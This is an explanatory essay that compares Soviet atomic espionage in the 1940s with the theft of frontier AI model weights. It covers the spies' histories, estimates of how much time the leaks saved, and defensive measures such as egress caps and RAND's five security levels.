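# Leaking Atomic Secrets and Leaking AI Model Weights: Where the Comparison Breaks Down

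## What was leaked then and what could be leaked now

During the Second World War, several people inside the British and American atomic bomb programmes passed secret information to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. Some people now worry that an employee or an intruder will steal an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model from the company that built it, and they compare this risk to atomic espionage. The thief would copy the model's weights, the numbers, often a trillion or more, that are set during training and determine what the model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, discusses leaked weapon designs and stolen weights in a single passage on information security.

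Leaked atomic secrets and leaked model weights have little in common as objects. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* describes a book in which the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel reconstruct one atomic leak. By their account, late in 1944 Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote a description of the implosion principle on a piece of paper. Implosion sets off a bomb by squeezing its core. Hall gave the paper to his old Harvard roommate, who took it to a Soviet officer in New York. The paper contained an idea, but the Soviet Union had no plutonium to try it on and did not test a bomb until nearly five years later.

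A file of model weights is much larger than the atomic secrets that were leaked, and much closer to a finished product. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models (those at or near the best capability of their time) in the terabytes, which a few portable drives can hold. Anyone with a copy, suitable chips and some technical skill can run the model and get the same work out of it as its developer does.

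### What a bomb programme needs

In a nuclear explosion, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. This basic science was not secret, and the hard part of making a bomb came after it. According to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), the US Department of Energy's account of spying on the American wartime bomb programme, scientists in Berlin had discovered fission before the war, and any well-read research physicist could see where it might lead.

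Most of the work of building an atomic bomb was getting fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium-239, pure enough to sustain the bomb's chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the almost identical uranium-238 takes enormous plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country has to make it from uranium-238 in a reactor and then extract it chemically from dangerously radioactive fuel. Either way, the country needs ore, factories and a great deal of electricity before it has the material for a bomb.

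A bomb also needs a design. The simpler kind works like a gun, firing one piece of uranium-235 into another so that together they are large enough for a runaway chain reaction. Plutonium does not work in a gun, because its reaction starts too early and blows the pieces apart. A plutonium bomb uses implosion instead. Detonators set off conventional explosive on all sides of the core at once, and the blast compresses it. The amount of material a chain reaction requires falls with the square of its density, so a core at twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much. The compression has to be very even, so Los Alamos put great effort into "lenses", blocks of explosive shaped to bring the shock wave to the core from every direction at the same moment.

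A state must also recruit or train different people to produce the fissile material, turn it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a delivery system, as Carrigan (2007) points out in *Learning to build the bomb*. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement learned from practice or from other people, not from documents. The programme also needs a test, because a design that looks right on paper may fail. The Americans held theirs, Trinity, in July 1945.

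### What an AI model needs

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The weights are the strengths of these connections. They are set by a training algorithm, not written by engineers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples.

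Developing an AI model takes data, algorithmic insight and compute. Data is the text, images and other material that developers collect, clean and filter. Algorithmic insight is the ideas and methods that let a developer train or run models better or more cheaply, including the choice of architecture, the structure the model has before training begins. Compute, the expensive input, is the supply of specialised chips and the power to run them. The main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a shorter, more labour-intensive phase then refines the model for particular uses. The same survey estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Neither figure includes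 salaries or failed experiments.

All of this produces the file of weights. Using the weights is a separate and far smaller computation called inference. In 2024, RAND put the price of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. That figure somewhat understates a thief's costs today, because newer "reasoning" models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute. A government that wanted to use a stolen model in every ministry and laboratory would also need far more compute than one person asking a question.

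The weights also lack a few parts of the product that customers use. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Anyone who stole one of the models would have to supply the rest, though they would not mind lacking the filters.

### Before the work or after it

Whoever received the implosion design therefore still had most of the work ahead, whereas a thief who obtained model weights would have most of it already done. The physics behind the design was public and the research at Los Alamos was costly, but the recipient still had to build reactors and chemical plants and test a bomb. RAND calls weights the culmination of everything that goes into training. It says a thief would still need compute for inference and the architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris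 (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief would also need some understanding of machine learning, but that all of these are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

A better wartime comparison for stolen weights would be a stolen bomb with the plutonium already inside. This comparison is still imperfect because the weights, unlike a bomb, can be copied to many machines within a day.

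But AI companies do have secrets that resemble Hall's piece of paper. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists research ideas alongside weights as the core of what AI developers have to protect. RAND notes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. Former OpenAI employees told reporters that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details underlying many of its projects (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a former Google engineer whom a US court convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for the benefit of China, including custom hardware designs and software for advanced training. What he took is much like what a spy took out of Los Alamos, since both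 were documents useful to someone who already had engineers and factories.

Model weights and the method for training them are separate things to steal. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that an attacker learns little about AI research from the weights alone. The thief gets this year's model but not the method for building next year's. Someone who steals the method still has to find the chips and run the training. Weights have already leaked on a modest scale. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

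The comparison with the bomb still holds in at least one respect, since both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities, but they see this similarity as good news for anyone hoping to control either. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model needs advanced chips for both training and running. Without such chips, a stolen file is about as much use as Hall's paper was without plutonium. How reassuring this is depends on who already has the inputs. In 1944 only the United States was making plutonium in quantity, while many governments and companies today own chips that can run a large model, though not always many copies of it.

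### The spies

Historians now count four wartime spies at Los Alamos. They did not confirm the fourth, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and a Communist who fled to Britain when the Nazis came to power in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy national when war broke out, released him, and in 1941 recruited him to their bomb programme. He offered its secrets to the Soviet Union late that year. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he later explained that the Soviets had a right to know. The British sent him to join the Manhattan Project in 1943, and from August 1944 he worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where, according to the Nuclear Museum, he specialised in implosion. Carr and McGehee (2021), both historians at the laboratory, judge in *The fourth atomic spy* that he played a major role in developing the implosion bomb,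 knew as much about it as anyone, and almost certainly gave the Soviets the most useful information they received. American codebreakers on the Venona project eventually found reports of his meetings in Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950, received the maximum sentence of fourteen years, and moved to East Germany after his release.

Ted Hall, who wrote the piece of paper, was also a Communist and a volunteer. He wrote in the 1990s that he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression", and had meant only to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. If Albright and Kunstel are right, he went further and supplied a written description of implosion. OSTI judged that his material was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he was never charged because the government would not reveal Venona in open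 court. He spent much of his later career in England, where he worked on methods for examining biological tissue.

David Greenglass knew almost no physics. He was an Army machinist on a team that made moulds for the explosive lenses. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him as a spy late in 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass believed he was helping an ally and creating a balance of nuclear power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *David Greenglass dies at 92; ‘40s A-bomb spy who betrayed his sister* (2014); he later said, "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist." In June 1945 he handed over sketches of a lens mould. After Fuchs confessed, investigators traced Greenglass through Harry Gold, the courier both men had used, and Greenglass named his wife and Rosenberg to the FBI. He got fifteen years in prison. The United States executed Julius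 Rosenberg and his wife Ethel, Greenglass's sister, in 1953.

None of the three knew that the other two were spying, and they knew very different amounts about the bomb. Fuchs understood the whole device, while Greenglass understood a part of it and picked up what he could from conversation, so what Moscow learned depended heavily on which spy was reporting. The thief's rank matters much less with model weights, because a junior technician with read access to the file would copy exactly what the chief scientist would.

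### From a leak to an advantage

A leak can fail at any of several steps before it changes anything between states. Someone has to get the secret out of the laboratory. The recipient then has to understand it. Soviet physicists had to work out whether the drawings were right, and a modern recipient would have to get an unfamiliar model to run properly. The recipient also needs plutonium to build the bomb, or chips and electricity to run the model. The secret has to stay useful for long enough to be worth the effort, and a bomb design clearly lasts longer, since a bomb that worked in 1945 would work just as well in 1949, while a model may look ordinary within a year or two. Finally, the recipient has to gain some power over others from having it.

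The value of a leak depends on what the recipient could do with it, how soon, and how much sooner than without it. If the recipient would have reached a given capability unaided at date T₀ but reaches it with the leak at date T₁, the leak is worth the time saved, T₀ − T₁. For example, OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

When a country works on the parts of a bomb project at the same time, a leak brings the finish date forward only if it speeds up the slowest part. Suppose a country needs three years to work out a design and four years to produce enough plutonium, and does both at once. A leaked design that takes two years off the design work saves no time overall, because the country still has to wait for the plutonium. It therefore matters whether the Soviet Union learned about producing fissile material as well as about design. Stolen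 weights remove the need for the training run and the research that led up to it, and for a recipient short of chips, those may well be the slowest parts.

T₀ is also a date nobody ever observes. Recipients have their own scientists, published research and sometimes other spies. In AI they also have open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs without access to its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private, though it cannot produce a model better than the best existing one. If a free model is nearly as good as the stolen one, the thief gained little, however much the stolen model cost to train.

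At the other extreme are recipients for whom T₀ never arrives. A terrorist group with no research programme would not have built a frontier model even in fifty years. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publishing the weights of a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower. Only the first part of the test, what the recipient could now do, applies to such a group, because there is no later date from which to count the months saved.

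## What the atomic spies passed on and how much time it saved

The Soviet Union, unlike a terrorist group, had its own nuclear physicists and would very likely have built a bomb eventually, so the value of its spying was the time it saved. Two historians who have worked with Russian sources disagree about how much. David Holloway of Stanford, who interviewed several of the Soviet designers for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks it was two or three years. Michael Gordin of Princeton, whose *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) is a history of the four years when only the United States had the bomb, thinks the spies may have saved no time at all.

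### What reached Moscow

The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to a 2009 history by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev that draws on Vassiliev's notes from the KGB's files. In a 2010 talk to the Carnegie Council, Gordin put the "very pertinent" material at about 1,000 pages. Even 1,000 pages could describe machinery and factories as well as ideas.

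The first big leak predated the Manhattan Project. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium, and proposed a way to enrich the uranium. John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents in Britain known as the Cambridge Five, got the report to Moscow by October, the same month President Roosevelt heard its conclusions. Holloway tells the story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018.

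Later leaks dealt mostly with making fissile material. Soviet cables from the spring of 1945 record that Fuchs had described electromagnetic methods of separating uranium isotopes and that Hall had also reported on separation. Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Americans enriched uranium. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, supplied data on the reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. He also handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, which a laboratory could learn something from but which was only about one seventy-millionth of what the MAUD committee thought a bomb would need. Greenglass supplied a piece of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism. In September 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs told Harry Gold how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium,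 from which Soviet officials could estimate how many bombs the Americans might soon have.

The most valuable information was probably the warning that a gun-type plutonium bomb would go off too early, because some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. According to Holloway, Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they did not know this. Fuchs and Hall both reported the problem and gave implosion as the solution.

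Historians disagree about how much more the two men explained. Gordin told his audience that they passed on only the basic idea of implosion, without formulas, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description, and the other accounts support him. According to Atomic Archive, in October 1945 a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb went to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief and the head of the Soviet bomb project. A Jackson Free Press reviewer who accepts most of the case in Gordin's book also writes that Fuchs gave detailed information on the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

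The spies missed some things, and the record of what they passed on has gaps. Agents told Moscow to expect the first American test on 10 July 1945, but it took place on 16 July. Holloway has seen no document showing that anyone reported the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he believes Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. Nobody knows in detail what Oscar Seborer, the fourth Los Alamos spy, handed over. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (Moscow Times, 2019) quotes a member of his spy ring telling an informant that Seborer had given the Soviets the bomb's "formula". Klehr and Haynes, who identified him, were still waiting at the time for the US government to release files on his work.

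Gordin also stresses that the material was patchy. Spies took what they could reach, and some of it was badly out of date. He says that none of the documents gave a scale, so Soviet engineers could not tell from them how large a factory to build, although Fuchs's production figures must have given them some idea.

### Why two sources were better than one

In 1941 Moscow did nothing with the MAUD report. The German army was advancing on the city, and a weapon that would take two or three years to build was no help against it. Beria also suspected that the Cambridge agents' material was a trap because it looked too good.

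A good physicist could settle some of these doubts by reading. When Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, read the MAUD report in late 1942, he concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He could follow its reasoning and repeat its calculations.

He could not check the warning about plutonium in the same way, because that required plutonium, and the Soviet Union had none. A false warning would have pushed Soviet designers from a simple gun design to the much harder implosion design, which a clever enemy might have wanted.

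Hall's report therefore mattered even where it added little to Fuchs's. Since the two men spied separately, American counter-intelligence could have deceived Moscow only by controlling both of them and keeping their stories consistent. If Beria saw a one-in-five chance that any given spy was a plant, and the two chances were independent, the chance that both men were plants would be one in twenty-five. The real figure would be somewhat higher, since a service that had caught one spy might well have caught the other. But a second source gave no protection against an honest mistake, because Fuchs and Hall both relied on measurements made at Los Alamos.

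The scientists had personal reasons to want reassurance. They told one another that Beria had listed the punishments he would hand out if the first test failed, and that after it succeeded he had crossed out "execution" and written "Hero of Socialist Labor". Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

Even with two sources, Beria ordered his scientists to check and recheck everything. Translators first had to put all of the spies' papers into Russian. Gordin says Beria set up several laboratories to do the checking in parallel. Beria also kept a separate team of German scientists, recruited in the summer of 1945, working on a bomb in case the Soviet team failed. Gordin calls the vetting an enormous part of the project's work, though in the talk he did not say how many months it took.

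Secrecy inside the project created more work. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the spies' material, and they had to sign a promise not to share it. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff how he knew things. Many of them assumed another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and he gained a reputation for marvellous scientific intuition. Holloway says the staff had to redo the work because they could not cite a source they did not know about. Many of them learned the truth only in the late 1980s and were shocked, since they had dismissed talk of atomic spying as American propaganda.

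Beria did not trust his own scientists either. On a visit to the plant that made plutonium metal, he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he could be sure that the lump he was shown was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that someone could have heated it, so Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down. Shortly after the 1949 test, Beria asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether the Soviet one had looked the same.

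### What the Americans published

Some information about the bomb was available to the Soviets without spying. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, head of the physics department at Princeton. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets could easily learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to show the project's tens of thousands of former workers what they could and could not discuss. The history was supposed to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within a year or two.

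The Smyth Report outlined the whole project. It described which methods of producing fissile material had worked, roughly how they worked, how many plants a programme needed and in what order the processes ran. It did not mention implosion, the secret that Fuchs and Hall had already passed on.

The Soviets could also share the report more freely than the spies' papers, which only a few people were ever allowed to see. They translated it and distributed it widely, and it became a primer for the engineers and workers who joined the project. Gordin thinks open publications of this kind, including testimony to Congress and newspaper articles, gave the Soviets most of the information they needed.

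Americans argued at the time about whether the report gave away too much. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the secrets worth protecting were technical details and that reporters would soon uncover the general picture. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the project, complained that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Gordin thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a symposium on Gordin's book (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), the historian Barton Bernstein says it remains unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb.

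Soviet physicists also learned from what the Americans did not publish. During the war Georgii Flerov noticed that an article of his had drawn no response in American journals, and that they had stopped publishing new work in nuclear physics. He guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. After Hiroshima everybody knew that a bomb would work, and two weeks later Stalin turned a small research effort into a crash programme.

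### How long the bomb would have taken without spies

Holloway wrote in 1994 that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. The first Soviet test was on 29 August 1949, so by that estimate the spies would have saved between 16 and 40 months. OSTI's estimate that espionage saved "at least 12 to 18 months" implies that the Soviets would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and February 1951, or later. In 2018 Holloway still thought that the Soviets would have proceeded "more slowly" without the spies, but he did not repeat the dates. His 1994 range appears to be an informed guess rather than a calculation.

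His main reason for thinking they would have got there is the strength of Soviet physics before the war. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, working in Leningrad, calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in an academic journal, and MAUD's work grew out of the same paper. The Soviet figure came within about a kilogram of the British one, with no help from Cairncross. The German invasion stopped the research before they could publish.

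Holloway thinks this strength also made the spies useful, because only advanced physicists could have made good use of the material they sent. The Soviet leadership was much slower than the scientists to see its value. In *Stalin and Intelligence*, a chapter on how Stalin handled secret reports, Holloway finds that Stalin kept his distance from the ones about the American bomb. Stalin approved a modest project in September 1942, and as late as May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway believes espionage would have helped the Soviet Union more if its leaders had acted on it during the war.

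After the Soviet archives began to open, some former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the first Soviet bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the idea that spies rather than physicists had produced it. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) describes a lecture in which they pointed to the physics done before 1941. Khariton had run the Soviet weapons laboratory and had reason to play down the spies' role. Yet he told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. That is good evidence that the design saved time, or at least that the two men best placed to judge expected it to.

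Kurchatov also wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a Communist Party official, that the intelligence had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). However, the project lost most of its time outside research. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but the project missed that date because of fuel problems. It was short of uranium ore, and its first plutonium reactor had to shut down for a year.

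If plutonium was the slowest part, a leaked design could have saved time only if the Soviets' own design would otherwise have taken even longer. The warning that a gun design would not work with plutonium may have prevented such a delay. Without it, Soviet physicists could not have discovered the problem until they had made and measured some plutonium, and their experimental reactor did not start until December 1946. They would then have had to invent implosion while the production reactors were already being built. The warning let them work on both at the same time. How much time this saved depends on how soon they would have noticed the problem. If they had found it early in 1947, they would still have had more than two years before the plutonium was ready, which might have been enough to develop implosion.

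The Soviets could also have waited until they could build a gun-type uranium bomb. Holloway says this would have been their first bomb if they had had the highly enriched uranium, but they did not get any until 1951. That date matches the early end of his range. This is only a rough check, because without the spies the Soviets might have put more effort into enrichment, and the spies also helped with enrichment.

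American forecasts from the 1940s provide another rough check, because the forecasters left espionage out. Gordin's 2023 essay *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects them. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, which meant 1951. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted about the same year. In 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the probable one. Groves said 15 to 20 years. All except Groves's forecast were close to Holloway's estimate, but Gordin warns against reading much into the agreement. The forecasters often did not say what they were predicting, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

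### The case that the spies saved no time

Gordin questions how much time the spies saved. If Soviet scientists tested everything the spies sent and ran parallel laboratories to do it, they were doing much of the work they would have had to do anyway. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he leaves open whether the spies saved any time, but he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty". He went a little further when answering questions at the Carnegie Council, where he said the Soviets would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" using public information alone.

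In his later essay, Gordin also argues that the uranium shortage, the ruined state of heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. Stalin overcame these by force, taking factories from Eastern Europe and putting the bomb ahead of an impoverished population. Physics was the one part of the work he could not speed up through terror. Gordin uses this to explain why American physicists forecast the date better than Groves did, but it also suggests a reason to take the spies seriously, since they helped with the physics.

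The argument about checking is weaker than it looks. Confirming an answer is usually quicker than finding it, and a team that has been told a plutonium gun will fail can plan around that long before confirming it. Reducing uncertainty can also save time by itself. A manager who trusts a design can order explosives and build workshops for it immediately, while one who doesn't has to wait for results or fund several designs at once. Beria did fund several lines of work, so he probably gave up some of this benefit, but it is hard to believe that he gave up all of it.

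The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, shows that intelligence could also be a poor guide. In 1948 Fuchs told the Soviets about an early American concept for one. The Soviets set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. Zeldovich's group saw Fuchs's information, but Igor Tamm's did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with a different design, and the Soviets tested that design first, in August 1953. The American concept never led to a working weapon. Tamm's group did better without the secret, although the Soviets already had a fission bomb under way when it started.

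Evidence can settle some of this dispute. Kurchatov's written assessments of the intelligence, which Russia has published, show that he took it very seriously. Nobody disputes that the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American one, that few people saw the spies' papers, or that Soviet scientists put a great deal of effort into checking them. The documents can also show whether Fuchs sent a sketch or a detailed description.

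Any estimate of the months saved is a judgement, because it depends on how fast Soviet physicists would have solved problems they never had to face unaided, and on how long the checking took. A better estimate would require the project's internal schedule, to see which teams were waiting for others. Gordin used documents that the Russian atomic ministry released, but censors had first removed secret passages. In his reply to Schweber and colleagues, he says that he resists counterfactual reasoning altogether and avoids it in the book, so his account is hard to compare directly with Holloway's. Holloway's two or three years remains the better estimate of the time saved, mostly because Khariton and Kurchatov acted as if copying was faster, but one year would fit the evidence about as well.

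### What the earlier date changed

The earlier Soviet test may have brought forward both the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs. Edward Teller, a physicist, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, already wanted a hydrogen bomb and used the test to argue for it. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with one. Soviet scientists had recommended their own in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing about it until Truman's announcement. Stalin then signed the orders within a month. On the American side, Gordin says the test was a pretext for policies that people had already prepared and did not cause them.

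In 1948 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin refused because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, and Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev write that he did so partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If they are right, the spies may have helped start the Korean War by speeding up the Soviet bomb.

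North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If the spies saved more than ten months, then without them Stalin would have had to make his decision without a bomb. OSTI's minimum of a year and all of Holloway's range are longer than ten months, but Gordin's "not much longer" might not be.

Stalin's motives are much harder to establish. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that a lot of evidence points to the test as a major motive for the attack, but that this remains unclear without the North Korean archives. He also pointed out that Stalin had no bombs left when he approved the attack, because he had exploded the only one. Any deterrent effect would have depended on what the Americans believed he had. The United States was not deterred, and its troops were fighting in Korea within weeks.

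Stalin was also willing to confront the United States before he had a bomb. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. Holloway warns against reading the blockade as a sign that he would risk war, because Stalin distinguished between raising tension and going to war. Backing the invasion of South Korea was closer to war, so the bomb could have mattered more in 1950 than it would have in Berlin.

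American combat troops had also left South Korea in the summer of 1949, which made it look less likely that the United States would fight for the country. The Communists won the Chinese civil war that October, so Kim had a friendly power on his border. Either change could have persuaded Stalin even without the bomb, and he left little written evidence of how he weighed them. Gordin writes that Stalin's true views on the bomb "remain a cipher". The bomb probably made it easier for him to agree to the invasion, but nobody has shown that he would have refused without it.

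## Getting a secret out of the laboratory

The atomic spies had little trouble carrying what they took. Hall's description of implosion fitted on a piece of paper, and Greenglass sketched the lens mould from memory. Fuchs understood the whole device and could have explained most of it to another physicist without notes. Searching bags at Los Alamos could not stop spies from leaving with what they had learned at work.

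Nobody can memorize a model's weights. Writing down a trillion numbers at one a second would take about 32,000 years. A thief has to move a file instead, and the file is big enough that the people guarding it have a chance to notice the transfer.

### The size of the file

The size of a model's weights depends on how many there are and how many bytes each one takes up. A model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 1.05 terabytes at one byte per weight, and twice that at two bytes per weight, which is more precise.

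A byte is eight bits, so the 1.05-terabyte file is 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it takes 14 minutes at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, which is slow even for a home connection, it takes nearly 10 days.

Capping the traffic that leaves a data centre is therefore a serious defence. A security team probably couldn't spot, investigate and stop a transfer in fourteen minutes, but it would have a good chance in ten days. The cap also works against a thief with a valid password, because it applies to everyone.

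It does not protect ideas, though. The 10,000 pages that the atomic spies sent to Moscow would come to about 30 megabytes as plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. The same 10-megabit connection would carry them in 24 seconds.

A company cannot set the cap as low as it likes, because answers to customers leave by the same cables. If a model sends 100 million people 1,000 words each per day, at about six bytes a word, it sends 600 gigabytes a day, or about 56 megabits per second. A connection with that capacity could carry the 1.05-terabyte file in under two days. Companies can cap traffic most tightly for models that they have not released, which are often their best ones. A cap also does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the company still has to control who gets near the machines.

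### Guarding the weights and letting ideas go

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that AI companies should concentrate on protecting weights because they cannot protect everything. His "security doomers" are people who think keeping AI systems safe from the most capable states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worth it. He agrees with them about most secrets. An algorithmic insight is easy to remember and can be passed on in a sentence or two, and researchers keep what they know when they change jobs. He suspects that protecting most of these insights would be too burdensome.

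Weights are easier to protect because they are large and because almost nobody needs to handle them. A customer sends a question to the company's computers and gets an answer back without touching the file. The company's own researchers can do most of their work the same way, including some kinds of further training. RAND similarly suggests that companies give staff "copy-resistant interfaces", which let people use the weights but not read them out in full.

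Brundage roughly sketches how this would work. Weights would leave a data centre only if several people approved the transfer. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and staff would review anything else. Guards would protect the building, and nobody would get near the chips without several other people being aware of what they were doing. The company would hire experts to try to break in, and would apply the strictest rules only to its most sensitive models. The goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than building one.

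He offers two precedents. Nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons both well guarded and ready to use, and companies that run the internet's encryption have protected private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The keys are the closer match, since millions of people rely on them every day without seeing them. But a key can sit inside one small device, while a popular model runs on many chips, often in several data centres, and every copy needs the same protection. So the keys are good evidence that people can use a secret without having access to it, but much weaker evidence that a company could protect a large model this way cheaply.

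Brundage admits that some of the technology is not ready. Confidential computing, one of the main tools, protects data even from people who control the machine processing it. When he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, confidential computing did not yet work for full-sized commercial models, and nobody had tested it enough to know whether it would withstand a serious attack.

The most common objection is that security slows companies down. Brundage thinks no leading developer is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be out of the question. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Brundage proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for security research and publish the results,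 so that no company has to bear the whole cost. This would make good security cheaper, but a company that skipped it would still move faster than its rivals unless the law required every company to have it.

Another objection is that a rival can use distillation to get much of a model's ability without stealing anything. Brundage replies that distillation has limits. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen conclusively shown, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. This is only one case, and an old one. Distillation makes stealing less attractive, but the original model could still be much better than any distilled copy, particularly if the company has never let the public use it.

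Some people also argue that weights are not worth much because DeepSeek supposedly matched o1 for a few million dollars, but Brundage says the true total was far higher. He also expects training costs to keep rising, so some models will always be worth protecting, even if most are not.

The most serious objection to Brundage's plan is that it doesn't protect ideas. A rival that can learn how to train a model from a few conversations may not need the weights. Brundage answers that ideas are useful only to someone with the hardware to apply them, and that governments can control hardware fairly well. His case for concentrating on weights therefore depends on chip controls. If a country has plenty of chips, protecting only the weights would leave much of what it could steal unprotected.

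Ideas may also have become easier to steal in bulk since he wrote. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now search that much material quickly. Beria, by contrast, needed translators and several laboratories to make sense of 10,000 pages. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither the weights nor all the critical details of its models.

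### RAND's five security levels

RAND rates the protection of model weights at one of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
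| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | One hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | One thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

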